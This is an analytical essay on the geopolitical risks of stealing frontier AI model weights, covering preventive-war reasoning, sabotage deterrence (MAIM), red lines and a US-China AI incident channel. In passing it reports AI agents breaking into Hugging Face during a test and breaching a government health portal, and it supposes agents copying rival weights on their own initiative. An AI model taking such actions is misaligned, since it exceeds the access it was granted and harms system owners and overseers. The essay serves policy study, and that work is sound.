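Sabotaging a site's power supply or cooling would stop the model running there. This would hardly affect a hacking unit, which could run a model of the size discussed earlier on 16 processors somewhere else. It would do more against a state that was using the model across a whole country or for AI research. In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that the response to an attack on AI facilities would depend largely on how destructive and outrageous it was and how clearly the target could attribute it. If a fire might have been an accident, the target's leaders would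 have an excuse to do nothing, but they could also retaliate by staging a similar accident in Virginia.

A military strike would destroy the processors and kill people, but it would be no more certain to destroy the last copy of the weights. If China were the thief, the strike would also be an attack on the mainland of a nuclear power. Beijing could strike comparable targets in return. Mueller lists laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power stations and the researchers themselves as possible targets of attacks meant to hold back a rival's AI, and the United States has more data centres to lose than China.

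### Why force would have to come early

The theory of preventive war explains why leaders might consider a missile strike even if it could not reliably undo the theft. A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to do worse by fighting later. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why two governments that both know war is wasteful would fail to find a settlement that suits them better. One of his answers is that a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its strength later, so its rival may fight while the odds are still good. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that this problem arises when power shifts quickly and by more than the costs of fighting.

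Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states dispute something worth 100. If the victim of the theft fought today, it would have a 60% chance of winning, and each side would lose 5 from the fighting itself. Fighting now is therefore worth 60 − 5 = 55 to the victim. Once the thief has put the model to use, the victim's chance of winning falls to 45%. The thief would then expect 55 − 5 = 50 from a war, so it would accept no settlement that gave the victim more than 50. The victim does better to attack at once, because the 15-point fall in its chances is larger than the combined 10 that the two sides would lose by fighting.

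That reasoning assumes that an attack would stop the decline. After a theft of weights it would do so only if it caught every copy. Call the chance of that q. If the attack missed a copy, the victim would end up fighting at the worse odds, which is worth 45 − 5 = 40. Attacking beats waiting only if

q × 55 + (1 − q) × 40 > 50, so q > 2/3

The chance of catching every copy would start to fall almost as soon as the file arrived. A 1,050-gigabyte file takes 14 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, which is ordinary inside a data centre (1,050 × 8 ÷ 10 = 840 seconds). A competent thief could have copies in several cities within a day, probably before the victim had identified the thief.

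An attack might look rational for a few hours after the theft, but after that it could recover nothing. The victim's leaders would know that each hour they spent checking the evidence made an attack less likely to work. Better detection by AI companies is desirable for nearly every other reason, but it would make leaders more likely to face this choice between checking the evidence and attacking in time. The US Navy never faced it over the Walker ring, which had been spying for 17 years before it was discovered.

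Bargaining would not easily help, because the thief could not prove that it had deleted every copy of the weights. This is an unusually pure case of Fearon's commitment problem. A government that gives up a reactor, by contrast, can let inspectors watch the demolition.

If the leaders mainly feared automated AI research, they might think they had months to act. Research on that scale needs thousands of processors, housed in large buildings that satellites can see, and destroying those would limit what the thief could do with the model, however many copies it held. This is the more coherent argument for force, but also the more worrying one. The temptation to strike would last as long as the stolen model stayed ahead, and the thief would have good reason to protect its data centres with air defences, which its rival might mistake for other military preparations.

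#### Why nuclear weapons change the sum

The example above assumes small losses from war. If each side expected to lose 60 instead, attacking would be worth 60 − 60 = 0 to the victim, even if the strike was certain to destroy every copy. Losses could be far greater in a war that might turn nuclear.

In a later chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most work) is unlikely to let any state escape nuclear retaliation. A disarming first strike would need thousands of steps to go right, and nobody could rehearse it. A state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle its weapons in. North Korea is already fairly safe from invasion, though its economy is tiny beside those of its enemies. If the loser of an AI race would keep this nuclear protection, even a theft that looked decisive would harm the victim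 less than its leaders feared. Fearon does not think the danger justifies pre-emptive attacks.

He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more tends to win, even if its army is weaker. This is a strong argument against bombing a Chinese data centre over stolen model weights, because the bombing would give China a much stronger reason to care than the theft gave the United States.

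I find no good answer to the substance of Fearon's argument, but Mueller explains why it might not settle the matter. He thinks leaders' beliefs about advanced AI will affect stability more than the facts will. Fearon grants that panicked responses become more likely if AGI seems to be arriving soon.

History mostly supports the expectation of restraint towards strong states. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first bomb test in October 1964 and decided against it. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons, and neither went to war over the strike. A strike on stolen weights would also achieve less than a strike on a reactor, because the thief could keep copies elsewhere.

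### Two scenarios of a theft

*AI 2027*, the best-known account of what might follow a theft, is a month-by-month forecast written as fiction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025. In the story, China steals a model called Agent-2 from OpenBrain, an invented American company, in early 2027. An AI system monitoring the company's network detects the transfer, and the company tells the White House.

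In retaliation, the president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, the Chinese company that will use the model. But China has already moved much of its computing power into one heavily guarded zone isolated from outside networks, so the attacks do little immediate damage. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious, while DeepCent's engineers hurry to get Agent-2 running.

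The retaliation in this story fails, as one would expect, because a state planning to steal a model can prepare for the response before the theft. After the cyberattacks fail, only military gestures remain. No one in the story decides that a stolen file is worth a war, but the theft brings ships and aircraft closer together near the place where the two countries are most likely to fight, and a collision there would be dangerous regardless of why they were there.

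This is weak evidence. The outcome is one the authors found plausible after running about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments, but they do not seem to have published counts of how players responded to thefts. The story also assumes that the stolen model can speed up AI research, and the American reaction would make less sense without that assumption.

The other scenario comes from *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether the American government could cope with several kinds of AI crisis. An American company has built a model that, by early estimates, makes the company's research ten times faster. The company does not trust its safeguards and plans to stop development for at least a few months. American intelligence has picked up signs that foreign governments know about the model. The company has spent heavily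 on security, but not enough to keep out a state, and an insider helps a foreign power steal the weights.

The thief then uses the model to build stronger ones. Wasil and colleagues see at least two ways this could lead to catastrophe. The thief may lose control of the models because it skipped the pause that the company thought necessary, or it may find adequate safeguards and use the models for cyber and military attacks on other countries. The first possibility matters for the risk of war because losing control would harm the thief too, which gives the two governments something to discuss even while they accuse each other.

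Wasil and colleagues say very little about the aftermath of a theft. Once the weights are out, they write, the government "has few options" and may need international coordination among everyone who holds them. They do not discuss a strike. They focus almost entirely on preventing the theft by locking down the data centre, negotiating with the suspected thief, or disrupting its hackers before they act.

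That last measure moves the risk of escalation to before a theft. Foreign services presumably plan to steal frontier models all the time, so disrupting any service that seemed to be planning a theft would mean hacking Chinese intelligence more or less permanently. American forces already do some of this under the policy of stopping hostile cyber activity at its source, and it has not caused a war. But an operation launched in a hurry, on a warning that a theft was hours away, would be more likely to go wrong.

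### What research on cyber escalation found

Most specialists once worried that hacking would lead to fighting. The evidence collected since has been fairly reassuring.

In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider presented Americans with hypothetical attacks on the United States, varying the means of attack and the damage independently. Respondents were much less willing to retaliate forcefully against a cyberattack than against a conventional or nuclear attack that did the same damage. People seem to treat cyberattacks as a separate category, regardless of the damage.

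Officials and officers behave similarly in wargames. Schneider studied six large games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016, and in five of them the players used offensive cyber operations only after conventional fighting had begun. They were also reluctant to respond to cyberattacks on their own side. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen counted 272 actual cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and found that they seldom escalated.

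In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan explain the pattern. A state that wants to retaliate by hacking may not have the right access in time, because operations take months to prepare. The effects are uncertain and usually limited. Using a secret way into a network tends to reveal it, so the state loses a source of intelligence. A victim will rarely respond with military force, because few cyber operations do enough harm to justify it.

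Several of these reasons also apply to stolen weights. Copying a file does no visible damage, so there would be no pictures of wreckage to anger the public. Erasing the copy would require access to Chinese networks that the United States might not have or might not want to reveal.

Borghard and Lonergan's last reason does not apply here, because it depends on the harm being small, and a government that thought a theft decisive would believe the harm was enormous. The survey is also limited, because its respondents were ordinary citizens reacting to damage, whereas after a theft a president and a few advisers would decide based on a forecast of damage.

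The 272 operations are also weaker evidence than they look. Even if none of them helped cause a war, the risk could still be about 1% per incident, because observing no events in n trials rules out only rates above roughly 3 ÷ n (3 ÷ 272 ≈ 1.1%). A 1% risk of war between nuclear powers is large. The figure also applies only to incidents like those counted, none of which involved an AI model.

In a more recent set of wargames, described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer had 580 players work through a crisis between nuclear states. Some teams learned that they could hack the enemy's nuclear command system, and some that their own system was vulnerable. Fear of being vulnerable did not push players towards early nuclear use. The greater danger came from teams that fought more aggressively because they were overconfident in their own hacking.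 A government that had just stolen the world's best hacking model might well be overconfident too, and so might a victim sure that its hackers could erase the stolen copy.

No published wargame appears to have tested the case that matters most here, in which a government has just lost a model it considers decisive and has a few hours to act. Such a game would not be hard to run. The organizers could tell half the teams that the thief probably has one copy and the other half that it has many. If the first group chose force more often, that would be evidence for the period of danger described above.

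Governments have occasionally used force against hackers. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas was using for cyberattacks. But Israel and Hamas were already exchanging rockets and air strikes that weekend, and Hamas had no comparable means of retaliation. The case shows that there is no taboo against bombing hackers, but it is little evidence of whether a government would start a war by doing so.

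### What a declared line adds

A public red line might prevent some thefts. It can also make those that happen more dangerous.

The most familiar problem with a red line is that it commits the leader who draws it. On 4 September 1962, President Kennedy warned that the gravest issues would arise if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. Nikita Khrushchev had decided to send them months before, so the warning came too late to deter him. When American aircraft photographed the sites in October, Kennedy told his advisers that he should have said in September that he did not care. A red line around model weights could go wrong in the same way. Washington might announce it in January and learn in March that the weights had been stolen the previous autumn. The president would then have to punish a theft that his warning could not have stopped.

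A red line also invites testing. A thief could test Washington's resolve by taking a model a generation old, or by copying a fraction of the file, which is useless without the rest. The president would then have to impose serious penalties over something trivial or let everyone see that the line was not firm. Gekker and colleagues worry that declaring a line would advertise which files are worth stealing. It would also tell a careful thief which related acts, such as recruiting the engineers, were safe.

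The most awkward problem is that others could apply the line to the state that drew it. The obvious case is an American intelligence service copying a closed Chinese model, but an American company's AI agent could also copy one without anyone planning it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If an agent took a Chinese laboratory's weights, Beijing could cite Washington's own declaration against it, and Chinese generals could cite any mention of force.

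Vague wording adds to these risks. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the United States declare, as part of its foreign policy, that it would treat an attempted theft of weights as a threat to national security "and respond accordingly". Chinese officials could take that to mean anything from sanctions to missile strikes. Because the declaration would cover attempts, which are probably frequent, American officials would soon have to show what they meant by it.

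#### The case against silence

Saying nothing in advance is also dangerous, because officials would have to devise a response during a crisis. Wasil and colleagues describe how this might go. A junior official receives an alarming report about a model and does not know whom to tell. A senior official hears about it and does not understand why a research tool is a security threat. By the time the right people have met, the government may have "days or weeks" to act. The senators' talk of war after SolarWinds suggests that calls for escalation might shape a response made without a plan.

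Wasil and colleagues therefore want the government to write plans with defined triggers and practise them in regular drills. A president could learn from these plans, in advance, some of the facts that are hardest to absorb in an emergency, above all that bombing a data centre would probably not destroy the last copy of the stolen weights.

Miles Brundage, who has also written a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, adds that rules are more credible when each clearly specified trigger has its own response, ranging from mild to severe. He would keep even military threats available in extreme cases, but he distinguishes a threat tied to known standards from a strike that a state launches because no standards exist. He is writing about international rules for AI safety and security that China would have agreed to, so his argument supports a unilateral American line less strongly.

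On balance, the risk of drawing a red line depends mostly on what it threatens. If a president promised sanctions, he could carry out the threat without moving military forces, and he could answer demands for a harsher response by pointing to the penalty he had already announced. If he kept every option open, he would formally commit to very little, but Chinese planners would prepare for the harshest interpretation and American hawks could insist on it.

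Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against any AI-enabled weapons its rivals build, so that it can get through the transition to AGI without disaster whoever leads. These preparations would also lower the stakes of a theft, because a president who believed the country could absorb the loss of a model would feel less need to act within hours. By contrast, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of war as high in a world where states hold back one another's AI by threatening sabotage.

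### The incident channel

The United States and China, the two governments most likely to face this crisis, have agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI emergencies. On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The Chinese government confirmed the announcement the next day. The two statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

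Neither statement defines an incident. The Greek outlet InfoCom noted at the time that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, the consultant who had worried in July about the talks collapsing, told VOA that each country would first need its own rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. The two countries would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other.

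None of the examples that experts gave VOA was a theft of weights. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's network and forcing the hospital to close. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, included deliberate attacks that use AI, and said an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

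In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but published reports do not say that the channel had begun to work. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included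 this agreement. Even if both sides keep to it, it would not remove the danger described here, which is that people would make the decision themselves but too fast.

The channel could help most if nobody had ordered the theft, because a government that had stolen weights on purpose would not use it to say so. If a Chinese company's agent copied an American model on its own initiative, an early call from Beijing would help far more than a denial after Washington had found out, particularly if China had already reported smaller incidents that embarrassed it. The channel could also help after a deliberate theft if the stolen model began attacking systems that its new owners had not chosen as targets.

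The United States would have reason to hesitate before calling Beijing about a theft, because the call would reveal that the Americans had detected it, and perhaps how. The call would also warn the thief to make more copies, so a president considering force would be tempted to stay silent in the hours when talking mattered most. Triolo thinks that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

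A hotline does not guarantee that anyone will answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China refused. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two sides should make a habit of talking before an emergency. Through routine calls about minor incidents, each side would at least learn who answers the phone.

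## Could tolerating theft make an AI race less dangerous?

A government that expects to copy its rival's best model has less reason to attack the data centre where the rival is training it. Some theft might therefore make an AI race safer, even though each theft harms the company it targets. This argument is fairly strong for spying that shows each side how far the other has got. It is much weaker for copying weights, because the lagging country would have to believe it could keep stealing, and the leader would lose time it might have spent on safety.

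### Theft as a substitute for attack

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper that opposes an American race to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything), describes a dilemma in which rivals may keep pace with the American project if their spies can get into it, but may attack it if their spies can't. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar point in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or "stealing their best models".

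Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lagging country would lose 100 if the leader shut it out for good, and 60 in a war that was certain to stop the leader. Call its chance of copying the decisive model in time p. If a copy would save it from the whole loss, then waiting costs it (1 − p) × 100 on average, so it does better to wait if

(1 − p) × 100 < 60, so p > 0.4

In this example, a two-in-five chance of theft is enough to prevent an attack. But a copy would probably not spare the lagging country all of its loss. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China might never need to attack if it could still steal weights late in the race, but adds that its shortage of processors might keep it from competing even with the same models. If a copy spared the lagging country only half the loss, p would have to exceed 0.8 to prevent an attack.

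This is a problem for Hendrycks and Khoja's example. Russia has far fewer AI processors than China, so a stolen model would help Russia hack but would do little to stop the United States from pulling ahead in research. Theft would therefore do the least to reassure the country they think is most likely to choose war.

The Soviet Union was in a similar position between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. It stole the design, built its own bomb and did not go to war over the American monopoly. But it had no good way to strike American laboratories, and Klaus Fuchs's spying probably saved it two years at most, so it might well have waited even without it.

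### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known theory of how rivals might respond to an AI race is in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's AI project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

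The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would disrupt a rival's project before it succeeded. The threat could deter even if nobody could prove who had carried out the sabotage. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. Sabotage would start with cyberattacks and could extend to a data centre's power supply, with missile strikes as an extreme last step. Under MAIM, data centres would ideally be built away from cities, so that sabotage would harm fewer people.

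MAIM depends on espionage, because a government must know how far a project has got to threaten it at the right moment. Hendrycks explained this in a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He wanted the United States to spy more on foreign AI programmes and prepare cyberattacks on their data centres. He said China hardly needed to spy more, because American AI companies were "basically an open book". One unknown flaw in Slack, the messaging service they use, would let Chinese spies follow nearly everything, he said.

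#### Objections and replies

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a threat of sabotage may not deter, because a country that stops its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would if the project were sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined country would still have to spend money and time protecting its project, and that governments could aim the threat at the riskiest methods and so push rivals towards safer ones. Their reply is a reasonable defence of a weaker claim, that the threat would make the race slower and more careful rather than end it.

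David Abecassis fears that AI could recursively improve itself within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections estimate months to years. Rehman and colleagues also worry that a state might launch sabotage too early because of bad intelligence. The reply is that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, and that inspections and regular talks would reduce it. Better spying would also reduce it, and this is the strongest argument for tolerating espionage.

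Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could win a decisive lead when they are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion, in which AI automates AI research, could quickly turn a small lead into a huge one. They quote Dario Amodei's remark that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Nobody can settle this yet, because no company is known to have fully automated its research.

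Delaney has since estimated the probability of each step in the theory, with the United States as the leader. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect a near-total loss of power if only America had superintelligence. If China did expect that, he gives a 60% chance that it would act and delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about 25%. The first two alone give 42%, his implied chance of Chinese sabotage serious enough to matter, though much of that sabotage might be hacking. These are one researcher's judgements, but they are not low, and he is a critic of the theory.

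### Security against terrorists but not superpowers

Hendrycks's view of company security follows from MAIM. He wants strong protection against terrorists and other groups that no threat would deter, since they could use a capable model to develop biological weapons. But he thinks companies should not try to keep out a superpower. He told Frazier that doing so would take many years and damage American competitiveness, because companies might have to dismiss their Chinese researchers or require security clearances. It would also make the race less stable. Delaney likewise lists forgoing RAND's highest security level among the policies a supporter of MAIM might adopt. With weaker security, rivals would see more and could use cyberattacks where they might otherwise need missiles.

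Most advice on AI security opposes tolerating theft. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) warns that the theft of advanced AI could have immediate and catastrophic consequences for Americans, including in financial markets and critical infrastructure. Others agree with Hendrycks that security is expensive. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage explains that if one company sharply tightened its security while others did not, it would slow its research and products, partly because fewer employees could work with the weights. But he thinks shared investment in security research could lower the cost, which weakens the case for staying vulnerable.

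#### Seeing a model and copying it

Hendrycks's argument about stability mostly concerns information. He compared his advice with the Open Skies Treaty, under which former Cold War enemies let one another fly unarmed aircraft over their territory to take photographs. The treaty let a country observe its rival's tanks. It did not let anyone take them home. (The United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021.)

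A commenter on *nuclear espionage and ai governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that knowing a rival's progress makes a race less dangerous. If neither side can spy, each has to assume that the other is at least as far along, so it spends as little as it can on safety and considers drastic action. A government that knows it is six months ahead can be more careful.

None of this requires copying weights. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, China could probably tell that an American project was near superintelligence from its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' activity. A company could also protect its weights without hiding its progress. A cap on outgoing traffic, for example, would block the theft of a terabyte file but not of a few messages. Someone who accepts MAIM could therefore support strong protection for weights and still accept spying on progress.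 But defences that kept intruders away from the weights might also keep them from sabotaging a training run.

#### Why the distinction may not hold

Security that stops terrorists but lets in Chinese intelligence depends on a wide gap in skill between them, and AI is narrowing that gap. A criminal group using a model like GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards could soon attempt intrusions that once required a state. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also notes that AI may change how much expertise it takes to steal weights.

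A theft also means that others could steal the model from the thief. The NSA could not keep its own hacking tools secret, and a foreign intelligence service might guard a stolen model no better. Terrorists could get the model through Moscow or Beijing even if the original developer's security was good enough to keep them out, and no one could then recall it.

### What theft does to the race

A developer with a lead can use some of it to test its models and improve its safeguards. If American companies are six and a half months ahead, they can pause for three months and still be three and a half months ahead. After a theft, the same pause could put them three months behind if the thief kept working at the American companies' usual pace. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks was easier because the company had a lead.

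*Against racing to AGI* argues that theft and distillation can erase much of a country's lead, which makes a decisive advantage harder to win and racing for one less sensible. This applies to a government that wants military dominance, since it gains less from racing if rivals can copy the result. A company that wants customers loses few of them to a foreign intelligence service, which is unlikely to sell the stolen model on the open market, but it does lose time it might have spent on safety. Since companies set most of the pace at present, theft would probably speed the race up more than it slowed it down.

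*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes a similar point using the fictional theft in *AI 2027*, which sets off a rush to copy and enlarge the stolen model.

#### Whether a rival can count on stealing

Tolerating theft makes the race less dangerous only if the lagging country expects to keep stealing. To stay close to a fast-moving leader, it would need a new copy about every two months, or six a year. If each attempt had an 80% chance of success, the chance that all six succeeded would be 0.8⁶ ≈ 26%, well below the 40% needed in the earlier example. This somewhat understates the country's prospects, since a later theft could make up for a failed one. But if its intelligence service could promise only the next copy, its leaders would not be reassured for long.

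The leader cannot promise to remain easy to steal from, either. No company would sign such a promise, and its insurers and customers would object if it tried. If the lagging country learned that a secure data centre would open in six months, it would have a reason to steal everything it could before then, and might also have a reason to attack if it thought the leader was close to recursive self-improvement. A government that relied on theft to keep the peace would therefore have to be careful about when and how companies improved their security, even though the companies have good reasons to improve it quickly.

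### Reassuring the rival

The leader could instead try to make its rivals less afraid. Liam Patell and Oliver Guest explore this in *Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026), a paper by researchers at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Delaney also works. They call threatening another country's survival "trampling", and ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not do this even if AI gave it the power to.

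They point out that a rival may doubt three things: that AI can give anyone such power, that the United States is about to get it, and that it would then trample others. Suppose that Chinese leaders put the probability of each at 90%, and that the costs are as in the earlier example. Their expected loss from waiting is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 ≈ 73, more than the 60 that a war would cost, so they attack. If American reassurance lowered only the last probability to 70%, the expected loss would fall to 57 and they would wait. A 20% chance of copying the model in time would reduce the loss about as much (73 × 0.8 ≈ 58). In this example, partial reassurance can replace theft.

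Some of the measures that *Demonstrating Restraint* proposes would need no new technology. A president could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force, and Congress could tighten its oversight of covert action. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Patell and Guest also discuss more speculative options:

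- The United States could put a large stock of AI chips in a country that it does not control, use them remotely, and forfeit them if it broke its word.
- It could build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack.
- It could install mechanisms that would automatically disable important American assets, such as military data centres, after an American first strike.

#### Why promises may fail

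Patell and Guest themselves raise the hardest objection, which is that a promise made today would have to bind the United States after it had become far more powerful. If an aggressive government would gain 100 by breaking the promise and lose 30 in reputation, it would break it. Spending money now to show goodwill doesn't help, because a government that planned to trample its rivals would gladly spend the same money to avoid being attacked first. The penalty has to come later and exceed the gain. Losing chips held abroad could in theory be such a penalty, but a country with overwhelming power might consider the loss trivial or seize the chips back.

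Even if China believed the current president, it might fear the next one, or fear what the current one would want once he had the power.

Checking the promise would be difficult too. The United States would have to show that it had no secret models and that nobody had altered the ones it disclosed. American officials could also remove a promise from their own model whenever they liked, just as a thief can train away a stolen model's refusals. Delaney doubts that anything Washington said or did beforehand could bind it afterwards.

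Patell and Guest accept that reassuring rivals would be very hard if they were sure the United States would gain this power and abuse it. They are more hopeful when rivals are uncertain, and note that the promise may only need to last until the rivals catch up. With China about half a year behind, that could be a fairly short time. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to MAIM's threats.

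#### Sharing access

A leader could also give its rivals some of what they might otherwise steal. In the interview, Hendrycks suggested that states might one day accept a superintelligence project if it shared the benefits clearly or involved several countries. *Demonstrating Restraint* leaves out measures that would keep countries' AI abilities in balance, so it doesn't assess this option.

Sharing access through the leader's own servers would be safer than theft in one respect, because the company could keep its safeguards and watch for misuse. But the leader could also switch off access, as OpenAI and Anthropic each did in June 2026, so a country that feared for its survival would much rather have a copy of the weights. Giving it one would remove the fear more reliably, but the weights could then spread further, as they could after a theft.

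### Fear of being left behind or fear of being robbed

People who would tolerate theft and people who would go to almost any length to stop it disagree mainly about which fear is more likely to start a clash. The first group worries more that the lagging country would attack because it expected the leader to become unbeatable, and the second that the leader would attack because a thief had just taken its advantage. The theory of preventive war covers both cases.

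There is more historical precedent for a country attacking to protect its lead than for a laggard attacking a nuclear-armed leader's research programme. Governments that lost important secrets did not publicly respond with force, but Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria to stop its enemies from acquiring nuclear weapons. In those cases the stronger country attacked a rival that was trying to catch up, much as an American president might attack a country that stole model weights. Neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, so these strikes are not a close guide to either danger.

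Several researchers doubt that AI would lead to preventive war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) acknowledges that states have fought to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, but argues that policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. It also argues that a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless is hard to imagine. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that such a conflict is unlikely because even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win quick victories in a major war. These arguments apply to both fears, though a theft looks less harmless than a company training a model.

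The most direct study of the question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND's Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, which sets out the factors that would make preventive war more or less likely. Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash among those who consider such a war least likely. *Import AI 430* (Clark 2025) quotes Burdette and Demelash on when leaders might take the risk. Leaders would have to believe that the change in power was decisive and irreversible, that it would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them, and that force could prevent it without a general war.

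A leading country whose weights had just been stolen would meet few of these conditions, because it would still have its own model and, after the first hours, could not expect force to destroy every stolen copy. A lagging country facing an automated American research programme might meet more of them, because the programme would depend on large data centres that the country could find and damage. On that reasoning, fear of being left behind is the more serious long-term danger, though theft may cause a more sudden crisis.

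There is little evidence yet that either fear is strong. Anthropic's share filing of October 2026 pointed towards automated AI research, which *Superintelligence Strategy* names as the trigger for sabotage. China responded publicly that autumn by holding talks about AI and objecting to American chip limits. Perhaps its leaders did not believe that automation was close. Or perhaps they expected to keep up, partly through distillation, in which case the safety valve was already working without anyone stealing a frontier model's weights.

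Later events could help separate these explanations. If American companies stopped distillation and China then became more threatening, that would suggest that copying had been restraining it. Wargames could test this sooner if organisers told some teams playing the lagging country that their spies could steal the leader's next model, and told the other teams that theirs could not.
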